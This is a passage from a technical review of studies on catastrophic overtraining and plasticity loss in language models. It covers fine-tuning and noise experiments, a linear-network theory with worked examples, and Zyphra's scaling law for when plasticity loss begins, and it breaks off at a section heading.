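Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that lower the loss on a task, which might do more or less harm than random directions. Springer's team fine-tuned the models on ten datasets and presented six in the main text. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions, StarCoder-Python contains programs, and SIQA contains questions about social situations. The other three are classification tasks: MR (whether a film review is positive), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and TREC (what kind of answer a question requires). The team used GSM8K only to test how well a model learns to predict mathematical text, since models this small can't be expected to solve the problems.

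The fine-tuning runs used 27 learning rates from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻³, with up to four passes through the data and early stopping. At any one learning rate, fine-tuning raised the C4 loss more in models with more pretraining. Higher learning rates did more damage, and at high enough rates the final C4 loss followed the same U-shaped curve as it did after noise was added. On some tasks, the loss on held-out task data also began to rise with more pretraining. One plausible reason is that predicting the task text partly depends on the general language ability that fine-tuning had damaged.

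A learning rate can only be called high relative to a particular dataset, because the level at which it becomes destructive varies widely between tasks. In the plots by Springer and colleagues, the highest rates that kept C4 loss within the team's limit ranged from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³, a 33-fold difference.

With the AdamW optimizer, fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate changes every model by a similar amount, though this isn't guaranteed. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on four datasets and found that the straight-line distance between the weights before and after was roughly proportional to the learning rate and roughly independent of the number of pretraining tokens.

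Small differences in distance matter because forgetting increases with the square of the distance. A later model that moved 10% further would forget 21% more, even at the same curvature. The distance plots are marked only for learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, a small part of the range in the experiments. Early stopping can also make distances vary, since it can give two models different numbers of training steps. Even two moves of equal length can cause very different amounts of forgetting if one goes in a more steeply curved direction.

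The noise test avoids these problems because the size and direction of the noise do not depend on the pretrained model. The growing damage must therefore come from the model itself, not from a change in how fine-tuning moves its weights. But a random direction in a space of millions of weights is unlikely to be one that fine-tuning would take, so the fine-tuning results are needed to show that later models are also more fragile in the directions that fine-tuning does take.

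### How much curvature explains

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the average damage from noise of strength λ, equal in every direction, would be

average rise in loss = ½ λ² Tr H

where Tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures along all the weight directions. Progressive sensitivity would then simply mean that this total curvature increases during pretraining.

Springer and colleagues compared this approximation with the true loss in three 30M models, trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. They moved the weights along a random direction and, separately, along the straight line from the pretrained weights to weights fine-tuned on AG News, a news topic classification dataset. The approximation was accurate close to the pretrained weights but far too low further out, both for strong noise and at the fully fine-tuned weights.

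Fine-tuning can therefore do more damage than one would expect from the curvature of the loss at the pretrained weights. A pretraining method that makes the loss flatter near those weights might not prevent all of this damage. Curvature could still be a good guide to which of two models will forget more, if the loss also rises more steeply further from the pretrained weights in models with higher curvature.

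### Fine-tuning at the best learning rate for the task

In practice, a developer would choose the learning rate that works best for the task, and a sensitive model may need a lower one. Springer's team repeated the comparison using the learning rate that gave each model the lowest validation loss on the task, and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs. The table shows where they report that the 30M model got worse with extensive pretraining.

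| Dataset | Loss on the task | C4 loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No decline reported | Worsens |
| StarCoder-Python | No decline reported | Worsens |
| SIQA | No decline reported | No decline reported |
| MR | No decline reported | Worsens |
| RTE | Worsens | Worsens |
| TREC | Worsens | No decline reported |

Choosing a learning rate for each model thus prevents catastrophic overtraining on one of the six datasets. On GSM8K, StarCoder-Python and MR, the extra pretraining damages only general language modelling, so a developer who only needs a model that is good at programming might still want the longest pretraining.

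The outcome depends on how fast the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. In the noise example, suppose the model trained on 16 billion tokens has a best learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and forgets 0.10, so its C4 loss rises from 3.42 to 3.52. The model trained on 128 billion tokens starts at a loss of 3.29, but its curvature is three times as high, since the same noise does three times the damage. If distance is proportional to the learning rate, this model's forgetting is proportional to the square of the rate, and it forgets 0.30 at the same rate as the first model.

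| Best learning rate at 128 billion tokens | Forgetting | C4 loss after fine-tuning | Compared with 3.52 at 16 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ (unchanged) | 0.30 | 3.59 | Worse |
| 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ (falls slowly) | 0.24 | 3.53 | Slightly worse |
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ (falls quickly) | 0.08 | 3.37 | Better |

Breaking even requires a fall of about 12%, to 0.88 × 10⁻⁴. Keeping forgetting constant would require a fall of about 42%, to 0.58 × 10⁻⁴, but the later model doesn't need this to break even because its loss starts 0.13 lower.

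Springer and colleagues describe three scenarios that correspond to these rows and also cover the task loss. If the best learning rate stays constant, the task loss and the C4 loss both eventually get worse. If it falls slowly, the task loss can keep improving while the C4 loss gets worse. If it falls quickly, both improve. The best rate presumably stays high when a task requires a large change to the weights, since smaller steps would leave the task half-learned.

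The scenarios are schematic, and the paper's text does not match the datasets to them. Judging by the outcomes, RTE resembles the constant case; GSM8K, StarCoder-Python and MR resemble the slow case; and SIQA resembles the quick case. TREC fits none of them, because its task loss gets worse while its C4 loss does not.

Checking these assignments requires measuring how the best learning rate changes, and in places the rates the team tried are too far apart for this. Between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, neighbouring rates mostly differ by 10 to 25%, but higher up, the rates tried were 1 × 10⁻³, 2 × 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³. If the true optimum fell by a quarter in that higher range, the measured optimum could stay the same or drop by half, and that would change the result in the example above.

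RTE and TREC are the most serious cases for a developer, because no learning rate in the search allowed the most heavily pretrained models to match the task loss of an earlier one within four passes through the data. This is a loss of plasticity, but task loss is measured on held-out examples, so it also rises when a model becomes overconfident in its wrong answers. RTE has only two labels, and a model that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A 30-million-parameter model may barely beat that. If so, the later models could be making more confident guesses without having become worse at learning. Accuracy or training loss would help separate these explanations.

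For GSM8K, StarCoder-Python and MR, it is unclear whether the later models are worse starting points. They reach an equal or lower task loss, so they might match an earlier model at a lower learning rate and with less forgetting. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that a learning rate below the best one can delay the inflection point but worsens task performance. They plot C4 loss and task loss separately against pretraining tokens, but the same runs could be used to plot the tradeoff between learning and forgetting for each number of pretraining tokens. Longer fine-tuning at a low rate might improve that tradeoff, since Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more general ability at equal fine-tuning loss.

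These results are compatible with both reuse and damage. Later models may learn programming better because pretraining has already built something useful for it, while also losing more of their ability to predict web text.

### Comparing the three sizes

If the inflection point depended only on the number of tokens, models of all three sizes would reach it at the same token budget under the same modification. If it depended on tokens per parameter, larger models would need proportionally more tokens to reach it. At the nominal sizes, the 30M model would need twice as many as the 15M model, and the 90M model three times as many as the 30M model.

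Springer and colleagues plot the noise and fine-tuning results for all three sizes, but they don't give numerical inflection points or compare the sizes in the text. They therefore don't report how far the inflection point moves with the number of parameters, either at equal tokens or at equal tokens per parameter.

Such a comparison would be difficult anyway because each budget is double the last, so the predicted difference between the 15M and 30M models is a single step. If the 30M model's loss started to rise at 32 billion tokens, or 1,067 tokens per parameter, the 90M model would reach that ratio at 96 billion, between the last two budgets. Its loss might have just started to rise at 128 billion, or the change might be too small to see.

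The paper's parameter counts are also inconsistent. It describes 15, 30 and 90 million as counts without embeddings, but the layer sizes it lists imply only about 2, 14 and 48 million such weights. The embedding table adds about 10, 19 and 29 million, so the nominal sizes are closer to the totals. Without embeddings, the 30M model is eight times as large as the 15M model, so its inflection point should come three doublings later instead of the one doubling implied by the nominal sizes.

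The three models have 3, 6 and 9 layers, and the larger ones are also wider. All three use the same peak learning rate and muP, a method that adjusts initialization and step sizes to a model's width. If the larger models proved less sensitive, the cause could be their shape or how well the learning rate suited them, as well as their number of parameters.

If the 90M model showed no inflection point, that would be weak evidence that extra parameters protect a model, because the 90M model was trained on fewer tokens per parameter than the 30M model. It would need 384 billion tokens, three times the longest run in the study, to reach the 4,267 tokens per parameter at which the 30M series ends.

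## A linear network in which every learned feature can be lost

Springer and colleagues also looked for a mathematical reason why longer pretraining would make a model more sensitive. They analysed a two-layer linear network, whose behaviour follows from a few equations, because language models are too complicated to analyse this way.

The network multiplies a list of d numbers, x, by two d × d tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, to give the output W₁W₂x. Pretraining teaches it to copy a target map, another d × d table. Any such map splits into d separate channels, each of which picks out one pattern in the input, multiplies it by a strength, and writes one pattern to the output. Mathematicians call these strengths singular values, and Springer and colleagues call them the features of the task. σₙ is the strength of the nth feature, counting from the strongest.

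If the network has learned a strength s for a feature whose target strength is σ, that feature contributes (σ − s)² to the pretraining loss, so a feature it has not learned (s = 0) contributes σ².

### One feature at a time

The learned strength s is the product of one weight in each layer. Both weights start at the same tiny value and stay equal, so each is √s. When training follows the slope of the loss downhill, the strength grows at the rate

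ds/dt = 4s(σ − s)

Growth is very slow while s is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when s reaches σ. Growth from a tiny value s₀ takes a time of about ln(1/s₀)/(4σ), so a feature of strength 3 appears in a tenth of the time that one of strength 0.3 takes. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) credits Saxe and colleagues (2013) with discovering these S-shaped curves. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the network passes through distinct stages, and at each one it has learned the strongest features almost completely and the others hardly at all.

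The number of learned features, n, therefore measures how long pretraining has lasted and stands in for the token count. The network learns features with strengths of 3, 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 at times in the ratio 1:1.5:2.5:5:10, so learning each of the last two requires doubling the training time.

This sequence depends on the features not interacting. In a language model they presumably do interact, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear whether networks still learn features one by one in that case.

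### Damage from random noise

As in their experiments on small language models, Springer and colleagues first add random noise to the pretrained weights, here with variance γ² for every weight. For a learned feature, the weight √σ in one layer multiplies the noise in the other layer and spreads it over d entries of the product W₁W₂, which adds dγ²σ to the expected squared error. The same happens with the layers swapped, so the total expected increase is 2dγ²σ.

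Learning the feature had removed σ² from the loss. Its net effect on the loss after noise is therefore

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = (2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

The feature helps if its strength is above 2dγ² and hurts if it is below. Suppose 2dγ² = 1 and the five strengths are those given earlier.

| Features learned | Strength of the latest | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
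| 0 | – | 14.89 | 0 | 14.89 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 5.89 | 3.0 | 8.89 | −6.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.89 | 5.0 | 6.89 | −2.00 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 6.2 | 6.65 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 6.8 | 6.89 | +0.24 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.10 | +0.21 |

The table leaves out a constant 1.25, which comes from the two layers' noise multiplying each other and is the same in every row.

The inflection point comes after the third feature. As a feature gets weaker, its benefit shrinks with the square of its strength but its damage shrinks only in proportion to its strength, so features below a threshold strength do more harm than good. Every later feature is weaker, so the loss keeps rising. Stronger noise raises the threshold and moves the inflection point earlier, as it did in the small language models.

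Springer and colleagues say this shows that catastrophic overtraining is inevitable under random noise. That holds only if the noise is strong enough to push 2dγ² above the weakest feature. If 2dγ² were 0.2 in the example, all five features would help.

The total curvature of the loss in this network is 4d times the sum of the learned strengths, so it rises with each feature the network learns. The model has no learning-rate schedule, so its sensitivity grows without the decay that Rofin and colleagues blame for such growth.

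### Fine-tuning on a second task

For fine-tuning, the network learns a second map with the same input and output patterns but different strengths. Springer and colleagues call the two tasks (α, r)-misaligned if every feature after the first r is more than α times as strong in the fine-tuning task as in pretraining:

σᵢ(fine-tuning) > α σᵢ(pretraining) for all i > r

Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its pretrained strength, p, to its fine-tuning strength, f, which raises that feature's contribution to the pretraining loss from zero to (f − p)². It follows that if the tasks are (α, 1)-misaligned with α above 1, forgetting grows with every feature the network has learned (Theorem 4.6). The proof in the appendix works whenever p and f differ, whichever is larger.

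Learning a feature also lowers the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, so its net effect can be to raise or lower the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. Take one feature with a pretrained strength of 1 and a fine-tuning target of 3. If the network has learned it, fine-tuning moves the strength to 3 and leaves a pretraining error of (3 − 1)² = 4. That is worse than if the network had never learned the feature, since the strength would then stay at 0 and the error would be 1.

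In general, learning the feature does harm when (f − p)² is greater than p², that is, when f is more than twice p. This is the basis of the first part of Theorem 4.7: without regularization, if the tasks are misaligned by a large enough factor after the first r features, each further feature raises the pretraining loss of the fine-tuned model. The proof assumes a factor of 4, which leaves room for approximation errors, but the equation gives 2.

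A fine-tuning task that erases the feature, with a target of 0, leaves an error of 1 whether or not the network had learned it. Erasure can therefore cancel the benefit of longer pretraining, but it can't make the result worse than if pretraining had stopped earlier. In this model, catastrophic overtraining occurs only if fine-tuning makes a feature much stronger than the pretraining task requires.

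Weak features are the most likely to overshoot, and the network learns them last. In the next table, the pretrained strengths are again 3, 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fine-tuning strengths are 2.8, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. Only the last two features are more than twice as strong in the new task as in pretraining.

| Features learned | Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | Forgetting | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning loss |
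|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.89 | 0.04 | 5.93 | 11.77 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 6.93 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0 |

Forgetting grows throughout, and the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is lowest with three features.

### Holding the weights back

Springer and colleagues also regularize fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the squared distance from the pretrained network. A learned feature then ends at a weighted average of the two strengths, (f + λp)/(1 + λ), and the harm begins only when f is more than (2 + λ)p.

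With λ = 1, the feature that started at 1 with a target of 3 ends at 2. Its pretraining error is 1 instead of 4, but its fine-tuning error rises from 0 to 1. In the five-feature example, the same penalty moves the inflection point from three features to four, and the full network's fine-tuning loss rises from 0 to about 0.5. This is the second part of Theorem 4.7: a stronger penalty delays the inflection point but worsens performance on the new task. (The formal version in the appendix prints the inequality for the inflection point the wrong way round, but its proof supports the main text.)

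### Forgetting less by failing to learn

Part of the less trained network's advantage comes from being unable to learn some features during fine-tuning. A feature grows at a rate of 4s(f − s), which is zero when s is zero, so a feature still at zero after pretraining can't grow. In the one-feature example, the network that learned the feature in pretraining ends with a fine-tuning error of 0. The other network learns nothing, so its pretraining error stays at 1 and its fine-tuning error is 3² = 9.

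This protection is also temporary. An unlearned feature in the actual network is tiny but nonzero, and the proofs assume that fine-tuning is too short for it to grow. With enough fine-tuning, it would also reach 3, and the two networks would end up the same.

The linear model therefore explains forgetting, but not why the most heavily pretrained small language models also did worse on the fine-tuning tasks themselves, RTE and TREC. This is an inference from its equations, in which every feature learned in pretraining lowers the final fine-tuning loss by f² if there is no regularization. The equations allow worse learning of the new task only when a penalty keeps a feature near a pretrained strength far above its target. With a pretrained strength of 3, a target of 1 and λ = 3, the feature ends at 2.5 and has a fine-tuning error of 2.25, compared with 1 if the network had never learned it,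 though lowering λ would avoid this.

A further inference about the learning-forgetting frontier is that the fully pretrained network can do better than the three-feature network on both losses. In the five-feature example, the fully pretrained network with λ = 0.6 has a pretraining loss of 0.80 and a fine-tuning loss of 0.29, while the three-feature network, fine-tuned without a penalty, has losses of 0.89 and 3.69.

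This holds for any choice of strengths. Each loss is a squared distance from one task's strengths. As λ varies, the fine-tuned network moves along the straight line between the two tasks' strengths, for the features it has learned. A network that lacks one of those features lies off the line, and for any point off a line segment, some point on the segment is at least as close to both ends. So if the fine-tuner can choose λ freely, more pretraining never worsens the frontier in this model. The theorems describe harm under a fixed penalty or no penalty, which is a narrower claim than saying that longer pretraining gives a worse starting point.

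### The same feature is reused and overwritten

*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives an exact formula for how each strength changes when a linear network already has the new task's input and output patterns. Fine-tuning then only changes how strongly the network uses its existing channels, and each strength moves steadily from its old value to its new one.

In this model, fine-tuning damages a pretrained feature by reusing it. Fine-tuning can move the feature to a strength of 3 because pretraining has already built it, but that same change makes the feature worse for the pretraining task. Determining whether language models reuse identifiable mechanisms in this way requires experiments on their internal components.

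Every feature is at risk here partly because both tasks use every input pattern. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, extends the linear model to three stages: pretraining, post-training on a target domain, and later fine-tuning on something else. Some of its features have the same strength in every task, so later training does not need to change them. Others are specialized: their input patterns appear only in the post-training data, so later fine-tuning has no gradient along them and leaves them intact. Later fine-tuning overwrites only the features that it uses and whose strength differs between tasks.

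Post-training can strengthen a specialized feature only if the feature already exists. If the pretraining data contains no examples of it, its strength stays at zero, and post-training has to distort shared features instead. If a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the target domain, a feature of strength β in that domain has an effective strength of αβ during pretraining. With α = 0.1 and β = 5, this is 0.5, which may be enough for the network to learn the feature.

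Feng and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 135 million parameters, which they pretrained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained on text about music and then fine-tuned on chemistry. Mixing music data into pretraining barely changed the music loss right after post-training, but lowered it after fine-tuning on chemistry. Retention also improved when they kept the total amount of music data fixed and moved some of it from post-training to pretraining, so the benefit did not come only from more music data. These results fit the linear account, though the loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the models formed separate features. They also suggest that how fragile an ability is depends on which data is used early in training, as well as on the number of tokens.

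### What the model leaves out about size

The linear network's parameter count can't be varied independently of its task. The network has 2d² weights, but d is also the number of inputs, outputs and features, so increasing d also changes the task.

Even for noise, the effect of size depends on how the noise is scaled. If every weight receives noise of the same variance, doubling d doubles the damage per feature, 2dγ²σ. If the total squared size of the noise is fixed instead, doubling d divides γ² by four and halves the damage per feature. To study parameters separately, one could fix the task and vary the width of the layer between W₁ and W₂. A width below d would cap the number of features the network could learn, however long it trained.

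## When models of different sizes begin to lose plasticity

Springer and colleagues trained three sizes of small model but did not report how the inflection point moves as models grow. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, studied a related question with eight sizes of model and much longer runs, of up to 1.9 trillion tokens. They tested each model many times during training, so both parameters and tokens vary across the tests. They measured plasticity but not forgetting.

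Psychologists first described loss of plasticity in neural networks around 2000. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of object apart. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it did worse. In another test, on scrambled pictures of digits, the narrowest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the widest lost some. These were small vision networks trained on artificial problems, so it remained unclear whether language models trained on ordinary text would lose plasticity too.

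### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

The Zyphra models range from 5 to 314 million parameters without the embedding table, or from 54 to 512 million with it. Each model's width is about 80 times its number of layers, so the larger models are roughly scaled-up copies of the smaller ones.

Each model trains on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting the cycle again. At the end of each 40-billion-token cycle, the team copies the model, trains the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and throws it away. The original never trains on Vietnamese, so the language is new at every test. The team chose Vietnamese because it belongs to a different language family from the other eight, which should limit how much training on them helps the model learn it.

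During each test, or probe, the team measures the loss on held-out Vietnamese text every 95 steps, about 100 times in all, and takes the area under the curve. A smaller area means the loss fell earlier or further. The published areas lie between 2.6 and 3.1, so they are evidently average losses over the probe.

Larger models have lower losses throughout, and this would hide any change over time in a plot of the raw areas. The team therefore divides each area by the same model's area after the first cycle:

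change after cycle k = 100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

where AUC_k is the area after cycle k. If a model's area is 2.70 after the first cycle and 2.73 after the thirtieth, the change is +1.1%, and the model has become slightly worse at learning Vietnamese. The baseline is a model that has already seen 40 billion tokens, so the score shows whether pretraining beyond that point helps or hurts.

The team also resets the optimizer at the start of every task. Otherwise, after a switch from French to Japanese, AdamW's running averages of recent gradients would still be based on French text, which could make training unstable or slow even if the weights were as able to learn as before. With a fresh optimizer, any slowdown must come from the weights. The learning rate warms up again for each task and then stays constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the results either.

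### Small changes, and later in larger models

The two smallest models get worse at learning Vietnamese from the first cycle on. The larger ones first get better, because what they learn from the other languages helps with the new one, and then get worse. The 83M model starts to get worse after the seventh cycle and the 106M model after the eighth. Larger models also improve more before they start to get worse. The 53M model's area falls by 0.5% and the 314M model's by more than 1.5%.

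Changes of about 1% are small compared with the effect of model size. After pretraining on a single language, the 27M model's area on Vietnamese is on average 6% lower than the 12M model's, so a larger model that has lost a percent or two still learns Vietnamese much better than a smaller one that has lost nothing. None of these changes resembles the collapse that Dohare and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

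The area also combines how fast a model learns with how well it performs at the end. Suppose a later checkpoint's loss is 0.5 higher than an earlier one's for the first 5% of the probe, about 480 steps, and the same after that. Its average loss would be 0.025 higher, or about 1%, even though both end up equally good at Vietnamese. Reporting the final loss alongside the area would show whether later checkpoints learn less or only start more slowly.

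The score is also hard to interpret because it combines two opposite effects. Pretraining on other languages helps with Vietnamese, but long pretraining makes learning harder. The curve turns when the second effect starts to grow faster than the first, which may be long after the model began to lose plasticity. Larger models gain more from the other languages, which alone could make their curves turn later.

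An example with invented numbers shows how large the delay could be. Two models both lose plasticity at the same steady rate, which adds 0.02% to the area with every task. Knowledge of other languages lowers the area by G × (1 − e^(−t/20)) percent after t tasks, where G is 0.5 for the small model and 2 for the large one. The total change is

0.02t − G(1 − e^(−t/20))

and it turns upward at t = 20 ln(2.5G). That is after 4 tasks for the small model and after 32 for the large one, even though both lose plasticity equally fast. One could test for this by using a probe on which earlier text is no help, such as a language with its vocabulary shuffled at random.

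### The fitted law

To relate the turning point to model size, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues needed to locate it more precisely than one probe per cycle allows. Probing after every language complicated the comparison, because the last language a model has seen affects how well it learns Vietnamese. In separate tests on three models, English helped the most. The gap between English and the least helpful language was 1.7% to 2% of the area, as large as the effect the team was looking for.

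They therefore probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help by similar amounts, and averaged every three consecutive probes. Each average contains one probe after each language, so most of the remaining difference cancels. The lowest point of the smoothed curve is the onset, T, counted in tasks of 5 billion tokens. The team then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of onset and size:

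T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters without embeddings. The table compares the measured onsets with this formula. Its last two columns divide the tokens at the measured onset by the parameter count, first without and then with the embedding table.

| Model | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from formula (tasks) | Tokens at measured onset | Tokens per parameter, no embeddings | Tokens per parameter, with embeddings |
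|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 4 | 30 billion | 6,080 | 550 |
| 12M | 6 | 9 | 30 billion | 2,490 | 370 |
| 27M | 16 | 19 | 80 billion | 2,870 | 690 |
| 39M | 18 | 25 | 90 billion | 2,280 | 650 |
| 53M | 54 | 32 | 270 billion | 5,040 | 1,670 |
| 83M | 54 | 46 | 270 billion | 3,250 | 1,280 |
| 106M | 62 | 56 | 310 billion | 2,920 | 1,270 |
| 314M | 118 | 138 | 590 billion | 1,870 | 1,150 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 2.77 × 10⁷. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is 1,800 tokens per parameter. For 7 billion parameters, the formula gives 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens, which is about 1,290 per parameter. The larger model has seven times as many parameters but can train on only five times as many tokens before it begins to lose plasticity.

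Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times the parameters can train on only 6.7 times the tokens before the onset, so the ratio of tokens to parameters at onset falls by a third. A developer who always trained on 1,500 tokens per parameter would stop short of the onset with a 1-billion-parameter model but pass it with a 7-billion-parameter one. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20, the formula predicts an onset only at about 2 × 10²⁰ parameters, far more than any real model has.

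According to Zyphra's summary of the work for a wider audience, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, small models lose plasticity at token counts that developers use in practice. For a 350-million-parameter model, the formula gives an onset of about 0.76 trillion tokens. Liquid AI trained its model of that size on 28 trillion, 37 times as many, yet Liquid AI's partner fine-tuned it successfully. If the formula applies to this model at all, the onset must mark the start of a slow decline, and a model can still learn well past it.

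### How firm the exponent is

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that adding parameters delays plasticity loss, but with diminishing returns. This holds only if the exponent is below 1, which eight data points don't quite establish. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. If the true exponent were 1, plasticity loss would begin at the same number of tokens per parameter in every model.

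The points scatter widely around the line. The 53M model begins to lose plasticity at task 54, while the formula gives task 32, and the 12M model begins at task 6 instead of 9. The 53M and 83M models have the same onset, as do the 5M and 12M models. The paper reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the onset would vary between models of the same size.

The method may explain the result for the two smallest models. Its first complete average covers the probes after tasks 2, 6 and 8, so task 6 is probably the earliest onset it can detect, and these models may have begun to lose plasticity sooner. Refitting the formula without them leaves the exponent at 0.83 but raises its standard error to about 0.18.

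The team also tried three other formulas. A straight line, in which each extra parameter delays the onset by the same amount, fits the eight points almost as well as the power law. It is worse at predicting a model left out of the fit, with a typical error of 31 tasks compared with 18. The two formulas give similar predictions at 1 billion parameters, 1.9 and 1.8 trillion tokens, but at 7 billion the straight line predicts 12.6 trillion and the power law 9 trillion.

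Both predictions lie well outside the data. A 1-billion-parameter model is 3 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, and a 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large. Based on the scatter of the eight onsets, the 95% prediction interval for a single new model is about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens at 1 billion parameters and about 2 to 44 trillion at 7 billion. Even these wide intervals assume that the same power law continues to hold.

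The result also depends on how parameters are counted. The embedding table makes up 91% of the 5M model's weights but 38% of the 314M model's. With embeddings included, tokens per parameter at onset mostly rise with model size (see the last column of the table), and the same kind of fit gives an exponent of about 1.5. The team excluded embeddings because their number depends mainly on the vocabulary and is a poor measure of the layers' capacity. This is the better choice for predicting large models, where embeddings are a small share of the total. But the diminishing returns are then relative to the parameters in the layers, and over the sizes tested, the onset grew faster than the total parameter count.

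The learning rate also differed between models, ranging from 3 × 10⁻³ for the smallest to 1 × 10⁻³ for the largest. The team chose these two values by training on 5 billion tokens of English, a tiny fraction of the length of the later runs. Lower learning rates may preserve plasticity for longer, which would explain some of the delay in larger models. Training one model size at several learning rates would show how large this effect is.

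### Training without changes of language

OLMo and most other language models train on a mixture that stays much the same for most of the run, without abrupt switches from one language to another. To test whether the switching causes the loss of plasticity, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the 5M, 12M and 27M models on a mixture of all eight languages, with a Vietnamese probe every 5 billion tokens.

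All three models again got better at learning Vietnamese and then worse, and the 5M model started getting worse before the 27M model did. Abrupt changes in the data are therefore not necessary for a model to lose plasticity. Repeated text probably isn't either, since the training sets hold 800 billion tokens and the 27M model got worse well before it had processed that many.

Whether switching languages makes the loss faster is less clear. The 27M model's area returned to its starting value after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The starting values aren't comparable, however, so this doesn't establish that the model declined more slowly on the mixture. The first probe came after 5 billion tokens of the mixture but after 40 billion tokens of alternating languages. The models were still improving early in training, so the one trained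 on the mixture probably started with a worse score and had to decline further to return to it. Measuring both curves against the same baseline, such as a model trained only on Vietnamese, would remove this problem.

Zyphra concludes that something fundamental to training causes the loss of plasticity, and that even modern large models may be losing it. The experiment supports this for three very small models trained at a constant learning rate. When the 27M model returned to its starting score, it had processed about 17,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, or 4,100 per parameter if embeddings are counted. The team did not report when plasticity loss began for models trained on the mixture, or fit a law to those onsets, so the formula describes only models whose data keeps changing.

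### The comparison with OLMo

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula agrees with the results for OLMo. It predicts that 1-billion-parameter models begin to lose plasticity at 1.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 7-billion-parameter models at 9 trillion. By their account, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo models became worse at fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion.

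The original figures differ somewhat. Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens and that the 7-billion-parameter model did not decline up to 3 trillion. The prediction for OLMo-1B is therefore about 28% too low instead of 10%. That is still close for an extrapolation, but the prediction interval runs from 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens, so almost any onset within OLMo-1B's run would have agreed with the formula. The result for the larger model is an even weaker test, because it fits every prediction above 3 trillion tokens, including the straight line's 12.6 trillion.

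The two studies also measured different things. OLMo-1B's falling scores on ARC and other general benchmarks after instruction tuning show forgetting, although Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat catastrophic overtraining as another name for loss of plasticity. Springer and colleagues list loss of plasticity as a related phenomenon and say that research on it has largely overlooked the growing damage to what a model already knows.

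The training also differed. The Vietnamese probe uses 5 billion tokens, as many as a full pretraining task and far more than instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH. OLMo-1B's learning rate decayed during pretraining, unlike the Zyphra models'. If that decay made OLMo-1B fragile, the two onsets have different causes and are close only by coincidence.

Sun and Dredze's experiments come closer to measuring plasticity. The gain from fine-tuning OLMo-1B on tasks it had not learned in pretraining stopped growing at around 2 trillion pretraining tokens. This would fit plasticity loss beginning at 1.8 trillion, though their scores are noisy.

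The formula can be compared with results from Springer and colleagues' 30M model without extrapolation. The model has 14 million parameters excluding embeddings, and at that size the formula puts the start of plasticity loss at about 53 billion tokens, less than half the length of the model's longest pretraining run. Task loss worsened on RTE and TREC, which suggests that the formula may be roughly right for some tasks, but there was no reported loss of plasticity with more pretraining on the other four datasets. Those tasks may gain more from what the model learned in pretraining, which would delay or hide the turning point.

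The Zyphra team could also have measured forgetting with little extra work. Before discarding each copy that had learned Vietnamese, they could have tested it on the eight pretraining languages and compared its losses with the original model's. This would have shown, for each size and token count, whether models begin to forget more at the same point where they begin to learn more slowly.

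## Is learning-rate decay the cause rather than token count?

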